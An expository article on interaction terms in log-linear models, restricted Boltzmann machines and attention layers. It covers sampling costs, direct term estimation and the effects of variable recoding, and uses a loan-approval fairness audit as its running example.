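The weakest rule did best, but the choice of rule made only a modest difference. Under strong heredity, the error sometimes dropped suddenly because an important larger term could not enter until its subgroups had. Most of the improvement came from allowing groups larger than pairs. A model with every pair and no larger groups had an error of 0.8281, and adding every group of three reduced it to 0.2644. All four selective versions had lower errors than that.

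If a model with strong heredity has no A–Y term, it has no larger term containing both variables, so an auditor can stop looking. Under the 30% rule, which is the weakest, A–X–Y can enter without A–Y, so the auditor has to search groups of every size.

### The cost of fitting

Every training step requires the model's own frequencies, and calculating them exactly means summing over all combinations of values. The income data has 650 billion combinations, so a computer that handled a billion per second would take 11 minutes to compute one sum. For the mushroom data, it would take almost three days.

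Enouen and Sugiyama therefore estimate the frequencies from artificial records. The standard method, Gibbs sampling, redraws one variable at a time given the values of all the others, so Z cancels. It is slow when a model has large terms, because if a term makes one combination of three values very likely, the sampler has to pass through less likely combinations to reach it. Enouen and Sugiyama instead redraw all the variables of a term together, and devote half of the effort to recently added terms, which change fastest. Even so, the two larger runs took days on a single graphics processor.

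They also need Z itself to decide when to stop adding terms. They estimate it by annealed importance sampling, which starts from a simple distribution with a known Z and moves to the fitted model in small steps. Each step requires only the ratio between two similar values of Z, and multiplying the known Z by all the ratios gives the fitted model's Z. Cossu, Del Debbio and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning determination of dynamical parameters*, took 10,000 such steps per run. The method can occasionally fail. Bulso and Roudi (2021), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables*, discarded a few runs whose results were clearly unreasonable, probably because the sampler had got stuck.

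Errors in the sampled frequencies distort the terms. Suppose the loan model's sampler persistently overstates by two percentage points how often group and loan match. Training continues until the estimate equals the 78.8% in the data, but the model's true figure is then 76.8%. Even if the other two pairs match the data perfectly, the A–Y term is now 0.50 instead of 0.69, and the odds ratio is 2.7 instead of 4. Unlike this persistent error, random errors of the same size, which are typical with 400 independent samples, would largely average out over many training steps.

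Enouen and Sugiyama report that very poor sampling makes training diverge quickly, so an analyst will notice it. A small persistent error is harder to notice because it does not cause this rapid divergence.

Analysts can avoid computing Z by training the model to predict each variable from the others, a method called pseudolikelihood. On the ten mushroom columns, this raised the lowest error from 0.2359 to 0.3498. The best heredity rule also changed from 30% to 50%, so the advantage of the weakest rule depends on the training method.

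### Estimating one term directly

Beentjes and Khamseh estimate interaction terms without fitting a model. For two yes/no variables, they take the cases in which every other variable is 0 and calculate the logarithm of the odds ratio. In the loan example, they would use only neighbourhood 0, where the odds ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. Larger groups of variables have similar formulas. As the data grow, the estimate converges to the true term under 0/1 coding, whatever other terms exist.

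Few cases may have zeros for all the other variables, and only those cases can contribute to the estimate. In one simulation of 20,000 people, six genetic variants affected height, and two of them interacted to add 5 cm. Beentjes and Khamseh estimated this interaction as 4.77 cm, with an uncertainty of 1.36 cm. Each of the other four variants was absent in half of the people, so only about one person in 16 lacked all four.

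They also tested the method on the Ising model, a physics model of yes/no variables on a grid where only neighbours interact. With 64 variables, 100,000 samples were enough at low temperatures, where interactions are strong and most variables agree. At a higher temperature, the patterns were more random and the method needed 8 million samples.

Knowing which variables interact directly makes the problem much easier, because variables that don't interact directly with a pair no longer have to be 0. When Beentjes and Khamseh fixed only each pair's neighbours, 100,000 samples were enough at the higher temperature too. Analysts who don't know the neighbours can look for them with statistical tests. Beentjes and Khamseh cite a benchmark in which such an algorithm processed a network of 5,361 yeast genes in under 12 hours on an eight-core computer.

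A large model can stay readable if each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a loan decision interacts directly with only five of 1,000 variables, at most 31 interaction terms contain the decision. The auditor is relying, however, on the tests for interactions to have found all five.

### Changing the variables

*Modeling Discrete Data with High-Order Vector Potts Models* (De Clercq, Moody and de Mulatier, 2026) extends a theory of high-order interaction terms from yes/no variables to variables with q possible values. MAHGenTa already handles columns with many values, but the new theory gives auditors a precise account of how a term's order depends on the choice of variables.

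The second bank, for example, approves 2/3 of the applicants who live in the neighbourhood that matches their group, and 1/3 of everyone else. In a model of group, neighbourhood and loan, this rule is a three-variable term. If we replace the neighbourhood column with a column B that records whether the neighbourhood matches the group, the rule becomes a single pair term, B–Y. The replacement loses no information, because group and B together determine the neighbourhood.

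An auditor who searched the new model for a term containing both group and loan would find none, although the probabilities are the same as before and B was calculated from the applicant's group. To interpret the terms, the auditor therefore needs to know how each column was made.

De Clercq and colleagues show that such changes of variables can turn a model with only pair terms into one with terms that involve more than two variables, or the reverse, while Z stays the same. If two analysts code the same data differently and both consider only pair terms, they can reach models that contradict each other. A selection method that allows groups of variables of every size can give them the same model, written in different variables.

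They also describe a simpler family of models that divides the variables into independent blocks and allows every interaction within a block. For these models, they derive an exact formula for the score that balances fit against complexity, so comparing them requires no sampling. This helps with computation more than with readability, because a block of five yes/no variables still has all 31 possible terms, and the variables may be combinations like B rather than columns in the original data.

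### What one hidden unit does

A restricted Boltzmann machine has visible units, which are the columns of the data, and hidden units, which are not in the data. Every connection joins a visible unit to a hidden one, so the energy has no term that involves two visible units. Summing out the hidden units produces such terms.

Take three yes/no variables, each joined with a connection weight of 2 to one hidden unit, which is either off or on. If q is 2 times the number of variables that equal 1, the hidden unit multiplies the weight of a combination by 1 when it is off and by e^q when it is on. The data don't record which case applies, so the model adds the two. On the logarithmic scale, the hidden unit contributes

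K(q) = ln(1 + e^q)

With none, one, two or all three variables equal to 1, K is 0.693, 2.127, 4.018 and 6.002. The interaction terms are the parts of these values that smaller groups can't explain:

pair term = K(4) − 2K(2) + K(0) = 0.457

three-variable term = K(6) − 3K(4) + 3K(2) − K(0) = −0.364

Each additional variable that equals 1 raises K by more than the one before (1.43, then 1.89, then 1.98), which makes the pair term positive. The increases level off near 2 because the hidden unit is by then almost certainly on, and this leveling off makes the three-variable term negative. The odds ratio between two of the variables is 1.58 when the third is 0, but only 1.10 when the third is 1, because the pair term and the three-variable term then add up to 0.093. A fourth variable with the same connection weight would add a four-variable term of 0.285. One hidden unit joined to 14 yes/no variables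 generally creates all 16,383 terms from 14 connection weights and a bias.

Bulso and Roudi derive the formula for groups of any size and for several types of hidden unit. The next table shows its results for the same three connection weights of 2, with no biases.

| Hidden unit | Values it can take | Pair term | Three-variable term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 or 1 | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| Linear | Any number | 4.00 | 0 |
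| ReLU | Zero or any positive number | 3.35 | 0.62 |
| Exponential | 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on | 40.8 | 261 |

An auditor can't tell how the variables interact from the connection weights alone. In linear machines, different sets of weights can also produce exactly the same pair terms. The interaction terms are more useful to read, and a computer can quickly calculate any term that involves only a few variables. Calculating a pair term requires only a few values of K for each hidden unit and doesn't require Z.

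The number of terms remains a problem. Bulso and Roudi point out that linear hidden units are the only type that never creates terms larger than pairs, whatever the connection weights, and that no type has a limit of three variables per term. But a group of variables can have an interaction term only if some hidden unit is connected to all of them. Connecting each hidden unit to at most three variables therefore prevents larger terms, though the model may fit less well.

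### Recovering terms from trained machines

These formulas give the terms in the machine, which may differ from those in the data. Physicists can measure the difference by training machines on simulated data with known terms. Cossu and colleagues used Ising grids of up to 16 by 16 variables and published a closed formula for extracting terms of every order. Beentjes and Khamseh report that training took longer and required finer tuning when the interactions were strong, and that the machines did not train well on only 10,000 samples. Direct estimates that used the known neighbours were more accurate and faster to compute.

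Di Sarra and Roudi (2026), in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, trained machines with three visible and four hidden units on exact probabilities, so there was no sampling error. In one test, the true main effects were around 0.9, the pair terms around 0.3 and the three-variable term around 0.1. Every type of machine matched the probabilities closely, but none recovered the terms exactly. The main effects came out too large, and errors in the other terms compensated. Exponential units were closest to the truth, while step and ReLU units were quite far off.

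In a second test, the true distribution had only one term, a three-variable interaction of about 1. The machines learned almost only main effects, yet their mismatch with the true distribution was only about 2% of its entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the data are). A model with three independent variables and the right averages would have a mismatch of 1.9%. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence that a machine has learned such an interaction.

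The machines also made the opposite error when the true variables were independent and had large main effects. They underestimated the main effects and compensated with interaction terms. An auditor could therefore miss a real interaction in one machine and report a false one in another.

Di Sarra and Roudi show that machines of this size can represent the missing three-variable term, but training from small random weights failed to find a solution that does. They suspect such solutions are too rare for training to find. In machines drawn at random, terms involving fewer variables were nearly always stronger, except when the machines had exponential units and large weights. When training started from large weights, an exponential machine with eight hidden units recovered the dominant three-variable interaction much better, but step and ReLU machines still replaced it with terms involving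 fewer variables.

Nobody knows the true terms for real data, but an auditor can check whether different machines produce similar ones. Bulso and Roudi trained machines of all four types on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 784 on-or-off pixels. With 400 or more hidden units, ReLU and exponential machines produced very similar pair terms. Step machines produced roughly the same pair terms multiplied by a constant, so an auditor would rank the pairs similarly but get different odds ratios. The three-variable terms showed no clear relationship between types.

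Part of this disagreement probably comes from noise. When connection weights are small, a term for s variables is roughly a product of s of them, so a relative error r in each weight grows to

(1 + r)^s − 1

If each weight has an error of 10%, a pair term could be off by 21%, a three-variable term by 33% and a seven-variable term by 95%. Bulso and Roudi conclude that terms for more than about seven variables would then be meaningless. In their machines, terms for larger groups were also weaker, so the least reliable terms individually contributed the least. This helps somewhat when describing the data in general, but less when an auditor asks about one particular group of three variables.

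### Further layers

With a second hidden layer, variables can interact without sharing a hidden unit. Suppose group is connected to one hidden unit and loan to another, and both units are connected to a third in the second layer. With connection weights of 2 and a bias of −2 on each hidden unit, group and loan have a pair term of 0.18, or an odds ratio of 1.20. An auditor who looked only for hidden units connected to both variables would miss this interaction.

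Bulso and Roudi's most general formula still holds when hidden units interact, but K no longer splits into a separate part for each hidden unit. With two hidden layers of 50 units each, an exact calculation can sum out one layer with a formula but must go through about 10¹⁵ combinations of the other layer's values. Calculating a single pair term takes four such sums. Approximations are possible, but their errors would affect the terms the auditor reads.

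### Neural networks with explicit interactions

Designers of neural networks can also choose layers whose interactions are easier to write out. A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. With two yes/no inputs, for example, a unit might compute

(2A + X)(A + 3X) = 2A + 7AX + 3X

since A² = A and X² = X. The interaction between A and X has a coefficient of 7, which follows from the connection weights by simple multiplication. A layer with many such units adds up their coefficients, so anyone can calculate the pair table of a single layer exactly, however large the layer is.

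Stacking bilinear layers brings the counting problem back. The second layer multiplies sums of pairs, so it can create interactions among four inputs, and a third can create them among eight. After ten layers, a term can involve 1,024 inputs. The coefficients are exact in principle, but any sizeable network has too many to write out.

*Boltzmann Attention* (Kim and Park, 2026) adds pair terms to a different part of the network, the attention layer. Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For each token, an attention layer scores the tokens available to that token and takes in more information from those with high scores. In the standard design, the scores are scaled to a fixed total, so a higher score for one token leaves less for the others, but no learned number makes attention to one token depend on attention to another.

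In Kim and Park's version, each visible position j has a variable sⱼ, which is +1 if the layer attends to it and −1 if it ignores it. For a position i that is gathering information, the energy of a pattern is

E = −Σ hᵢⱼsⱼ − Σ Jⱼₖsⱼsₖ

hᵢⱼ is the usual attention score and depends on the text. The pair term Jⱼₖ is learned in training and is the same for every text. If Jⱼₖ is positive, attending to position j makes attention to position k more likely, which could help the layer match an opening bracket with a closing one.

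The pair terms gave small but fairly consistent improvements. Kim and Park trained one-layer models to predict the next character in Shakespeare, using ten random starts for each setting. With four visible characters, the new layer only matched standard attention. With 12, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 1.08% lower, and with 14 it was 1.04% lower. On an artificial task of matching brackets across 16 positions, its accuracy was 2.89 percentage points higher. Kim and Park compared versions with and without each type of term and traced the improvement to the pair terms.

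These models are tiny because the layer sums over every pattern of attention, and the number of patterns doubles with each added position, reaching 65,536 at 16 positions. Kim and Park also trained a version using samples from a quantum annealer, a device that can generate low-energy patterns. This version remained competitive with the exact calculation, but it is only a first demonstration.

For 16 positions there are 120 pair terms, few enough to read. But a term such as J₃,₇ links the third and seventh positions regardless of which words are there, so it cannot show whether the model connects "nurse" with "she". Even a term that did so would describe only where the layer gets information, and the rest of the network determines how the model uses it.

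### Tokens and learned features

An analyst could instead write a log-linear model of the text itself, with one variable per position and the possible tokens as its values. For 14 characters, this gives 91 pairs of positions, the same number of pairs as in the income data. Kim and Park's Shakespeare text uses 61 different characters, so each pair table has 3,721 entries. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table would have 2.5 billion entries.

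The entries would also be awkward to interpret, because one would describe a "q" in third place followed by a "u" in fourth, and an entry in another table would describe the same two letters one place later. The analyst could use one table for all positions, which would reduce the number of entries but lose anything that depends on position.

In text, a sensitive attribute usually has no token of its own. A written loan application might reveal the applicant's group through a name, a school or a turn of phrase, any of which can appear anywhere in the text. Before searching for biased terms, an auditor would have to decide which tokens reveal the group, and could easily overlook some. A table with a column for group avoids this step because whoever collected the data has already recorded each applicant's group.

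Hidden units and other learned features can summarise many tokens or pixels in one variable, so a model of the features needs fewer terms. A pair term of 0.69 between two yes/no features still corresponds to a definite odds ratio. But someone has to find out what each feature responds to, and the label they give it may be wrong or incomplete. If an auditor labels the second bank's column B "lives in a typical area", the value of a strong B–Y term is still correct, but the term looks harmless because the label leaves out the applicant's group.
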